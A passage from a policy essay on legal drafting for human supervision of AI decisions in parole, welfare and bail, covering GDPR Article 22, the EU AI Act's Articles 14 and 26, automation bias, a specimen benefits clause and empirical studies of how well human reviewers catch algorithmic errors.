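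The GDPR has a longer record. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaking Article 22, on automated decisions, and partly for telling drivers too little about those decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* also reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

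Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR. Uber called it disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. A fine this size should get other companies' attention, but it came late for the drivers. A French human rights group had complained on behalf of more than 170 of them in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French privacy regulator. A driver who lost work in 2018 waited eight years for the ruling, and the fine doesn't compensate anyone.

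Fines are an even weaker remedy in parole cases. Both EU laws let member states decide how far to fine public authorities, and a fined parole board would pay with public money. A prisoner would gain more from a rule that voids an unlawful refusal and requires a new hearing within, say, 30 days. The board would also have to tell every prisoner whether it used AI, since prisoners can't complain about AI use they don't know about.

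### Three ways to ban AI from refusing parole

A legislature that wants to stop AI from refusing parole could use any of these wordings:

1. The parole board may not refuse an application by a decision based solely on automated processing.
2. Nobody may use an AI system to predict a prisoner's reoffending solely from profiling or personality traits.
3. The parole board may not use an AI system in considering an application.

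The table applies each of them to six systems that a prison service might plausibly buy or build.

| System | 1. Solely automated refusals | 2. Prediction solely from profiling | 3. Any use by the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole file and refuses by itself | Banned | Escapes | Banned |
| The same model recommends refusal and a member signs without reading the file | Disputed | Escapes | Banned |
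| A model scores risk from age, postcode and family, and members discuss the score at a hearing | Escapes | Banned | Banned |
| A similar model also uses conduct in prison | Escapes | Escapes | Banned |
| A spreadsheet adds up fixed points and refuses everyone below a cut-off | Banned | Escapes | Probably escapes |
| Prison staff use AI to write the conduct reports that the board reads | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

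Only Wording 1 clearly bans the spreadsheet, because it covers every kind of automated processing. Wording 3 depends on a definition of AI, and the AI Act's definition leaves out simple software that only follows rules people wrote. The prisoner has no reason to care about that difference, because a crude points table could be more unfair than a language model given the file.

The signed recommendation is the difficult case under wording 1. A court that followed SCHUFA might treat the recommendation as the decision, but the prisoner would need evidence of how the board usually behaves. Wording 2 does not cover it, because a model that reads the whole file does not rely solely on profiling.

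None of the wordings covers the AI that writes conduct reports, although those reports may influence the board more than any score. Extending wording 3 to the prison would cover it, but would also stop officers from using AI to correct their spelling. Even without this extension, wording 3 would stop the board from using AI to transcribe hearings, translate letters or find prisoners whose hearings are overdue, and in some of these cases the ban would keep people in prison longer.

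A better draft would set conditions for a valid refusal. For example, a refusal could have no effect unless a board member who has heard the prisoner decides to refuse and writes the reasons, and nobody could give that member an AI's score or recommendation beforehand. The board could still use AI for transcription and translation, but a refusal produced by the spreadsheet would be invalid because no member would have made the decision. The draft would also need a deadline for the board's decision and a right to go to court if the board missed it.

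Even under this draft, a member could privately paste the file into a chatbot, and an AI-written conduct report could influence the result. The board would also lose whatever accuracy a good risk score adds. A legislature that considered that loss too great could allow the score and regulate how members use it, but the law would then mostly impose a duty of supervision.

### Arguments against and for bans

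Unclear bans can deter lawful uses as well as harmful ones. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and that this creates legal risk that would put off investors. The terms "disproportionate" and "solely" in Article 5 raise the same difficulty, though the paper's criticism is not about that article. A welfare office whose lawyers can't tell whether a tool is legal may drop it, even if it would have found people missing out on benefits.

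Bans can also preserve human decisions that are worse than the AI's. The bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that an algorithm could keep many defendants out of jail without increasing crime. If a ban had kept such a tool out of the courts, nobody could have identified the defendants who were in jail because of the ban. Harm from an AI is easier to see, because someone can point to a harmful decision and the software that made it. Legislators are therefore likely to hear more about the harm AI does than about the harm it could have prevented.

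Evasion is a serious problem for bans on solely automated decisions, because a company that only wants to avoid a fine can hire the cheapest reviewers it can find to approve what the system decides. The case that led to Uber's fine was unusually easy because the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. If Uber had paid someone to click "approve" several hundred times a day, the authority would have had to show that the clicks were not meaningful review.

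Supporters of bans can reply that if reviewers are so easy to fake, a law that relies on them is weak protection, and it may be better to forbid the use altogether. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, think that overseers without enough training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they lend the system false legitimacy and reduce oversight to a "token gesture". A ban on social scoring avoids this problem because adding a reviewer cannot make the scheme lawful.

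Such bans are also easier to enforce. An inspector can find out whether a city runs a scoring scheme by looking at its contracts and software. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, the inspector has to study how they handle many cases, and do so again when the staff or the system changes. Clear bans also help people inside organisations. A junior official ordered to score residents can point to Article 5, but one told to review cases faster has no similarly clear rule to cite.

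Another reason to ban early is that a technology is easy to change before anyone understands its harms and hard to change afterwards. Eguiluz and colleagues use this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, to support regulation that adapts to new evidence, not bans in particular. Still, a welfare office that has replaced its caseworkers with an AI would find a later ban very expensive, because it would have to recruit and train new caseworkers. The dilemma is also a reason for caution, since legislators who act early have to guess which uses will be harmful.

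The strength of these arguments depends on the kind of ban. A ban on solely automated decisions keeps most of AI's benefits, but it relies on attentive reviewers almost as much as an open-ended duty to supervise AI does. A ban on a purpose or a whole system is easier to enforce, but it also stops uses that would have helped people. That loss seems small for a city's social scoring scheme, since better-targeted rules could do most of what the scheme does. It is much larger for bail, where keeping an accurate tool out of court could leave thousands more people in jail awaiting trial.

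## Drafting a duty of human supervision

A law that only requires "human oversight" of an AI settles very little. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) points out that knowing oversight matters does not determine what form it should take, who should do it or at which stage. If a legislature leaves these questions open, the organisation that buys the AI will answer them, and will be tempted to choose the cheapest answers.

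### Six choices for the drafter

Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 hardship claims a week and uses an AI to assess them. The rule must specify which claims a person will review. Reviewing only the claims that the AI marks as uncertain saves staff time, but it misses errors in the claims that the AI doesn't mark. A reasonable compromise is to review every claim the AI would refuse and a random sample of the rest.

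The rule also has to specify whether review comes before or after a decision takes effect. Review beforehand can prevent an eviction, but it makes people wait, and Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that this delay can do harm in emergencies. For urgent payments, the AI could pay at once and a person could check the decision later.

Human supervision depends on both what reviewers see and when they see it. If they get only the AI's summary, they can't tell what it left out, so they need the claimant's documents. If they read the AI's recommendation first, they may look for reasons to agree with it. Requiring them to record their own view before seeing it reduces that risk but takes longer.

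Reviewers also need the power to replace a recommendation without asking a manager. Paperwork can weaken this power. If reviewers must give written reasons to disagree with the AI but can agree with a single click, tired reviewers will find it easier to agree.

Drafters tend to leave out the time reviewers need. If the AI would refuse 400 of the week's 1,000 claims, spending half an hour on each takes 200 hours a week, or about six full-time reviewers. An office that hires two can give each claim about ten minutes, or it can keep to half an hour and fall another 260 claims behind every week. Reviewers can easily fake a minimum time per claim by leaving a file open. A limit on each reviewer's caseload is harder to fake, but it needs a deadline alongside it, or the office can let the backlog grow.

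Finally, the rule must say who is liable. Making reviewers personally liable would let the office and its supplier blame someone who had ten minutes to review each claim. Kandikatla and Radeljić call this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system's failure.

Claimants also need someone they can realistically sue. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive because claims about AI are hard to prove, but withdrew it in February 2025 (Bauer 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes defects easier to prove. But it covers losses such as injury and damaged property, so it would probably not help someone who lost only a benefit. It is simpler to make the office liable to the claimant and let it recover the money from its supplier.

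### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a useful starting point because it lists what a supervisor must be able to do. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building in the necessary features or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out.

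The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things:

- (a) They must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. In the welfare office, they might need to know that it handles irregular earnings badly. They would also need figures for the whole office, because someone who sees one claim at a time will not notice that refusals in one district have doubled.
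- (b) They must remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) They must interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.8 could mean that 80% of similar claims turned out to be invalid, or only that this claim ranks above 80% of the others.
- (d) They must be able to decide not to use the system in a given case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) They must be able to intervene or stop the system, so that it halts "in a safe state". For a factory robot, that usually means standing still. For a benefits system, standing still could mean that nobody gets paid, so the safe state is probably one in which existing payments continue.

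All five are abilities, and the provider has to enable them only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not require anyone to use them on a particular claim. Under that article alone, the office could let the AI refuse claims by itself while a supervisor watched the totals, although Article 22 of the GDPR might forbid that. A legislature that wants only people to refuse claims has to say so separately.

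Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify the match before the stadium acts on it. If each of them would miss one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred. The benefit disappears if the second person copies the first, and is likely to be smaller even if they don't, because a face that misleads one person often misleads another.

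The two-person check also has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can drop it if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Checking every match twice would slow down a busy border post, but a false match there can lead to detention or deportation, which is far more serious than missing a game at the stadium.

### The deployer's duty to appoint competent people

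As a deployer, the welfare office has its own duty under Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An office that gave the job to temporary staff with no power to change a decision would break this rule. Giving trained staff too many claims might also break it, depending on what "support" means, which the article does not explain.

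Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short for benefits decisions, since the logs could be gone by the time someone challenges a refusal a year later.

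Public bodies have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the assessment must describe the human oversight measures. The Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The assessment is a good opportunity to make an office write down its caseloads and deadlines before a backlog builds up that it would have to defend.

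An office can also take on the provider's duties by accident. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this can happen when someone changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. A manager who sets up an ordinary chatbot to assess claims could therefore make the office responsible for designing the oversight as well as staffing it.

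### Who has to prevent automation bias?

The Act requires supervisors to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it is unclear who must make sure they resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias (a systematic error in how people think). Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, and Article 26 does not mention it.

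But the provider controls only some of the causes. It can improve the screen and the instructions, while the deployer determines how many cases people handle, how tired they are and what training they get. The welfare office could give each reviewer 200 claims a day even if the AI's provider displayed a warning about over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will assume that giving notice fulfils the duty. They argue that it would not, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

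Enforcement is difficult too, because awareness is a state of mind. One bad decision rarely proves that a supervisor relied too much on the AI, so an investigator needs a pattern of decisions and has to know what the right ones would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring, in which a provider treats a system as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A supervisor who approves the list has not acted on the provider's warning sign, but the list may still be lawful, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check timestamps for signs that supervisors decided too quickly.

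Singling out one bias may also encourage the opposite mistake. A provider could protect itself by designing a system that constantly warns that its output may be wrong. Reviewers might then reject good recommendations that would have benefited claimants.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Laux and Ruschemeier, but the Act's defenders could make a fairly good one. Article 26 requires training and support, and a deployer could hardly provide either properly while ignoring automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this reading plausible. Defenders could also argue that the causes of this bias vary so much between workplaces that a detailed list in the Act would often be wrong. This is a good reason to leave the methods open, but it doesn't justify being unclear about who is responsible.

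Laux and Ruschemeier would fix the problem through the Act's technical standards, which would require both providers and deployers to keep up with research on how people work with AI. That remedy is slow. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, and it concerns quality management. Someone drafting a new law can avoid the difficulty by making whoever controls each cause responsible for it. The supplier would be responsible for the screen and the office for the caseload, and nobody would have to prove what a reviewer was aware of.

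### When the duties apply, and to which systems

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. That law is separate from the proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits, employment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
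| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's note says that the missing standards were one reason for the delay. Some older systems have even longer to comply. The Commission's draft guidelines say that systems already in use before a cut-off date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A welfare office that already has a system may therefore have more than three years to make it comply.

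The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk still appear to be a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has also promised guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, which could address part of Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism.

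The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare a decision, and providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that a system meant only to support a human decision can still steer it. According to LexBlog, the draft says that a provider cannot classify a system as low risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". If the final version keeps that sentence, the supplier of the welfare office's AI could not avoid Article 14, which is supposed to protect reviewers from over-relying on AI, just because reviewers are involved in the decisions.

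### One-way authority

A rule can concentrate reviewers on refusals instead of spreading them thinly over every decision. Under one-way authority, the system can approve cases, but only people can refuse them. *AllotNet* applies the same limit to humanitarian aid. Its system "may not reject anyone on its own" and can only queue cases for people to judge, so that someone who loses their aid can ask a person why.

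This rule protects people from having a claim refused without a person considering it. If the AI receives an unfamiliar kind of claim, such as one from someone whose records burned in a fire, the claim goes to a person who can make an exception. If the AI can also grant claims, people with simple cases get their money quickly, and reviewers have more time for the other cases.

The rule does little about wrongful approvals. People rarely complain about money they should not have received, so the mistake may go unnoticed for years, until the office demands repayment and leaves a poor family in debt. When the budget is fixed, a wrongful approval also takes money from someone else. *AllotNet* cites Novissi, a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach, and 53% of those it selected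 were not in the target group. The government's practical alternatives, which targeted by area, would have missed between 55% and 67%.

When the budget is fixed, ranking applicants can have the same effect as refusing them. If the money runs out after the thousandth name, the AI has in practice refused the next person, even though it formally rejected no one. One-way authority therefore suits a benefit that everyone who qualifies receives much better than it suits rationed aid. For rationed aid, human supervisors would have to approve the ranking criteria and check some of the cases near the bottom.

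Delay is a similar problem. In the welfare office with two careful reviewers, 2,600 people would be waiting after ten weeks, even though the AI had obeyed the rule throughout. Reviewers would also know that they saw only claims the AI had declined to grant, which could make them suspicious of every claim. Tests on a synthetic population, like those of *AllotNet*, cannot show how serious this would be.

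### A specimen clause for a benefits office

The following clause is for a benefit that everyone who qualifies receives. Its numbers fit the welfare office described above, and another office would need to set its own.

> 1. The system may grant a claim in full. Only a caseworker may refuse, reduce, suspend, end or close a claim.

This wording lets the AI grant a request on its own but not decide against the person who made it. It lists several verbs because an office could otherwise let the AI pay half of what someone asked for, or close a claim over a missing document, and say that it had refused nothing. In the EU, a national law would probably have to authorise the automatic grants, because Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to refusals.

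> 2. The caseworker must read the claimant's own evidence and record a provisional decision before seeing the system's recommendation.

The caseworker has to form a view before the AI can influence it. This takes time, and a hurried caseworker could still enter "refuse" without reading anything, but the record would include how quickly they did so and how often provisional decisions changed afterwards.

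> 3. The caseworker needs no permission to depart from the recommendation. The caseworker must give the claimant written reasons for the decision, whether or not it follows the recommendation, and say that the office used the system.

Agreeing with the AI now takes as much paperwork as disagreeing. Claimants also learn that an AI took part.

> 4. The office must decide each claim within 28 days. If it does not, it must pay the claim until it decides. Existing payments continue until a caseworker ends them.

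Without this line, the office could save money by letting claims wait. The obvious objection is that some people who do not qualify will be paid. A legislature worried about that could limit the interim payment to a basic amount, but if it sets the amount at zero, the office will have little reason to meet the deadline.

> 5. Each week the office must choose one in six of the system's grants at random and add them, unmarked, to the caseworkers' files. The office may not reclaim money from a claimant who gave accurate information.

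If the AI grants 600 claims a week, caseworkers will recheck 100 of them and can find out how often it approves claims wrongly. One in five of the files they review will then be a claim the AI approved, so they can't assume that every file deserves refusal. The office pays these claims as usual during the check. The rechecks add about 50 hours of work a week, which means hiring one or two more caseworkers.

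> 6. The office is liable to the claimant for every decision. No caseworker may decide more than 14 claims a day, and the office may not penalise a caseworker for departing from the recommendation in good faith.

Fourteen claims at half an hour each fill a seven-hour day. The limit addresses workload, a cause of automation bias that the office controls, and enforcing it doesn't require proof of what a caseworker was thinking. Placing liability on the office keeps the caseworker from taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

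> 7. The office must keep the full record of each decision until the deadline for challenging it has passed. A refusal that breaks any of these rules has no effect, and the claim stays open.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs might let the office delete the evidence too early. An unlawful refusal leaves the claim open, so under the 28-day deadline in the fourth line the office may have to start paying at once.

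## Testing whether human supervision works

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI to make 10,000 decisions, and 400 of them are wrong. Reviewers then check every decision. They correct 30% of the wrong ones, which leaves 280 errors, but they also overturn 2% of the 9,600 right ones, which adds 192. The office now has 472 wrong decisions, 72 more than before the review.

These reviewers leave 98% of the right decisions alone, so they are not especially careless. But the AI makes 24 right decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides can outweigh a fair number of corrections.

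### When review reduces errors

Call the AI's error rate e. The catch rate, c, is the share of its wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and the false-override rate, f, is the share of its right decisions that they overturn. Review removes errors at a rate of c × e and adds them at a rate of f × (1 − e), so it reduces the total only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the benefits office, e is 0.04 and f is 0.02, so the right-hand side is 0.0192. Dividing by 0.04 gives 0.48, so reviewers must correct more than 48% of the wrong decisions for the office to gain anything. If they correct only 30%, their false override rate must be below 1.25%. At 15 minutes a case, the review also takes 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

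A more accurate AI makes it harder for reviewers to correct more errors than they add. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and reviewers still overturn 2% of its right decisions, then in every 10,000 decisions they add 198 errors and can correct at most 100. Review that once helped could therefore start to do harm after an upgrade to the AI, even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

Reviewing the decisions where errors are most common is usually better. Suppose the AI refuses 4,000 of the 10,000 claims and 300 of those refusals are wrong. If the same reviewers check only refusals, they correct 90 errors and add 74, leaving 384 errors after 1,000 hours of work. The catch rate they need to break even falls to about 25%, or about 12% if the legislature considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment. This is a practical argument for one-way authority, in addition to the argument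 from mercy.

The formula only counts errors. Someone who thinks, like Susienka, that a prisoner is owed a human decision may accept some extra mistakes for the sake of respect, but they should still want to know how many.

### Can reviewers tell when the AI is wrong?

Planners have to assume that reviewers will catch some share of errors, and the share they choose may be optimistic. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. That might be reasonable when reviewers are looking for a mistake because the AI flagged one, but it is much less reasonable when the AI confidently recommends the wrong decision.

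*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested that situation with 27 radiologists. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. At these rates, even the most experienced group would catch slightly less than the 48% of errors that the benefits office needs to catch. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, but the result isn't necessarily too pessimistic, because people who rarely see an error may be even less alert to one.

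Explanations may not protect people from an AI's errors. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians which parts of an image the AI had relied on did not significantly protect them. Practice may not help much either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that wrongly predicted which fictitious patients would respond well to a treatment. The physicians treated a series of patients and saw results that contradicted the AI, yet they struggled to learn from them.

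Citations have a mixed effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The 736 decisions divide as follows:

| | Right after seeing the AI's answer | Wrong after seeing it |
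|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 498 | 23 |
| **Wrong at first** | 110 | 105 |

Nearly five times as many decisions improved as got worse. But when the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for the AI in the citations kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 for those who thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, but the gap is large enough to raise concern about relying on references to make an AI's advice safe.

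The AI also seems to have been more accurate alone than the physicians were with its help. It answered about 88% of 192 questions correctly, judging by the figures Chanda and colleagues report for its accuracy by citation support. A hospital that wanted only correct answers to such questions would have done better to use the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled earlier experiments, with 370 results from 106 experiments according to MIT Sloan. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while combinations tended to gain where people alone were better than the AI. Those experiments used much weaker systems than today's, but a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, reviewed in *AI Consilium* (2026), found much the same. Doctors who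 used an AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone.

A hospital that has already decided to keep its doctors in charge can still gain a lot by giving them a good AI. These results don't show that people do worse with AI than without it. They are more of a problem for a hospital that wants to make a good AI safer by having doctors supervise it.

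Some recent trials are more encouraging. In a trial of AI help for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. That figure doesn't measure how often people caught the AI's errors, because it includes all the observations in which the AI was right. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers work closer to that of a benefits office. A creditor can win a default judgment when the defendant never responds, and reviewers check whether the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. With an AI that pointed them to the relevant passages, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time. Citations may work better here because checking whether the debtor's address matches the one on the page is easier than judging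 whether a medical article supports a diagnosis.

An office might save time by sending reviewers only the cases in which the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 such questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. When people saw the AI's two best candidate answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time if it was right and 61% of the time if it was wrong. They could somewhat tell the difference, but seeing the suggestions didn't significantly help them on the questions the AI got wrong, where human review was most needed.

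### Supervising an AI that discriminates

An AI can also be wrong in a way that no single case reveals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay, then used the results to train AIs to predict who would make a good employee or borrower.

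Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and could earn more by choosing people who had performed well. One group worked alone. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the third that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

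The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Those who worked alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair AI still favoured Germans but not women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

The professionals often overrode both AIs, so automation bias does not explain this well. Even when an AI clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But their overrides did not target the discrimination. Their own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much as such preferences did for people working alone, and the AI's preferences had a further effect. Frequent overrides are therefore weak evidence that supervision works.

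The experiment's incentives may have made the professionals look worse than they are. The generic AI was somewhat more accurate, and most participants would have earned more by following either AI fully, so they had a reason to go along with discrimination. Real employers create similar incentives, though. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them that guidance and data on their own performance and biases. An office could also check the AI for discrimination before anyone uses it.

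### Whether reviewers feel responsible

Some people want supervision mainly so that a person takes responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how much choice a supervisor needs to take responsibility. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone in ten dangerous situations, such as bad weather, and had seven seconds to choose what it should do. An AI blocked the options it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. In the last situation, every option led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

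Participants with only one option felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. But accuracy improved only when participants had a single option, because the AI had then effectively made the decision. They could still reject that option but rarely did, probably because doing nothing would not save the drone.

The participants were amateurs in a simulation, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Still, the result is relevant to how human sign-off should be designed. A parole board member who can only approve the AI's refusal or leave the case undecided is much like the participants who had one option. Faas and colleagues also warn that a designer could make people feel responsible by adding a second option that is obviously bad. A good rule would therefore require real alternatives, such as release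 with conditions or a new hearing in three months.

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who knew they were in an experiment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. Reviewers may take more care when a real family's income depends on their decision, or less when they are on their 80th file of the day.

### Reviewers at work

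In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, called PxDx, flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match the diagnosis, and doctors could then sign the refusals in batches without opening a patient's file. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software and not AI, that it sped up payment for common and relatively cheap procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment.

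This reply is partly fair, since a patient who has had a blood test is better off than one who never gets an operation. But the patient may still have to pay for the test, and whether the software counts as AI doesn't affect the quality of the review. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. In the formula, such reviewers have catch and false-override rates of about zero, so their signatures leave the number of errors unchanged while making the refusals look like medical judgments.

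Bail judges have the opposite problem. As noted earlier, 90% of the judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues estimate that judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct before trial, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime, by 2.4 percentage points without changing how many people they released. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

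The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm by using relevant information it did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. If every judge had the same power to override the algorithm, a few would improve on its decisions but most would make them worse.

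The form of the advice also affects judges' decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This may be because a recommendation makes leniency less risky for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Public pressure can have the opposite effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct.

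### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

The best-known case of staff catching an algorithm's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, hotline workers decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, an algorithm has given them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the child will later enter foster care or be reported again. For the highest-risk cases, the system recommends an investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

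For some time, a technical fault gave workers wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the system marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers had probably identified real problems.

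Workers missed some of the system's errors. They investigated most of the families whom the system had wrongly marked as highest risk, and outside that group they were not clearly less likely to investigate when the score was too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers caught the errors they did because they could hear the call and check the original records, and because they had learned the job before they had the tool. New staff who have only worked with a score may not do as well.

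Staff also reduced a racial gap. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, calculated what would have happened if the score alone had decided:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

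The gap before the county introduced the tool was 7.8 points, so workers mostly kept the tool from widening the gap and hardly narrowed the existing one. These figures come from data that the county corrected after the original study. The correction left the racial gaps almost unchanged but reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, and in the second it was 2 points less accurate. An agency that had dismissed its call workers because of the first figure would have made a serious mistake. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about whether the tool alone or workers using it are more accurate.

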